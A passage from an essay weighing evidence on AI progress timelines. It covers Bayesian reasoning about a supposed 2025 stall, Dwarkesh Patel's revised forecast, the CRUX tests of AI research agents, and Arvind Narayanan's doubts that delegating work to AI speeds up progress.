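Results like these are much stronger evidence about the technology than any product launch. Suppose a year like 2026 had a 5% chance of following a stall in progress and a 50% chance otherwise. Someone who was 70% sure in October 2025 that progress had stalled should then have become only about 19% sure. Such a year is ten times as likely without a stall, and it would take thirteen independent acts as informative as the launch of ads to provide equally strong evidence.

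It was therefore wrong to infer a stall from the product launches. If OpenAI's leaders had not lost faith in autumn 2025, Newport misread their conduct. If they had, they were mistaken about their own technology just before it took off, and premise 5, that the leaders would know if AGI were near, looks doubtful. Without that premise, nobody can infer from their conduct when AGI will arrive.

Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind supports the same conclusion. In December 2025 he took companies' spending on training models in office skills as a hint that AGI was not imminent, and he expected it in a decade or two. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) defended a forecast of superintelligence by 2030. His view of existing models was the same, and he still thought it "totally wrong" that GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work. Companies were also still buying the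 training, and their suppliers' revenue had soared. But he now expected AI to speed up AI research, which he had found much less convincing a year earlier.

There is still reason to doubt particular dates. Researchers running a series of tests called CRUX gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to judge the results. In the October 2026 round, agents running GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had a week and $10,000 of model use each. They designed better experiments than earlier agents had, but the authors still rejected both pieces of work, according to the Taiwanese news site yam News. Two cases are a small sample, and the judges knew that AI had done the work. But the agents had trouble giving up on unproductive ideas and responding to criticism, and an automated researcher would need both skills by March 2028.

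The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan warns against equating delegation to AI with faster progress. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, he argues, yet they release software only moderately faster and still need people. He expects the same in research, where people will still do the work between tasks because nobody can specify it well enough to hand over. Williams is also sceptical of the most dramatic forecasts, but he thinks AI's boosters are right about the direction and that the best arguments against the forecasts concern how fast and how far AI will go. Someone who agrees with him about the direction can still doubt Amodei's claim at Davos that AI would replace the work of all software developers by early 2027.

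The progress of 2026 is also not evidence that the leaders were sincere in 2025. Someone can predict a boom to attract investors while privately doubting it, and the prediction can still come true. To learn what Altman believed when he launched Sora, an outsider would need to know what he was telling colleagues that autumn.
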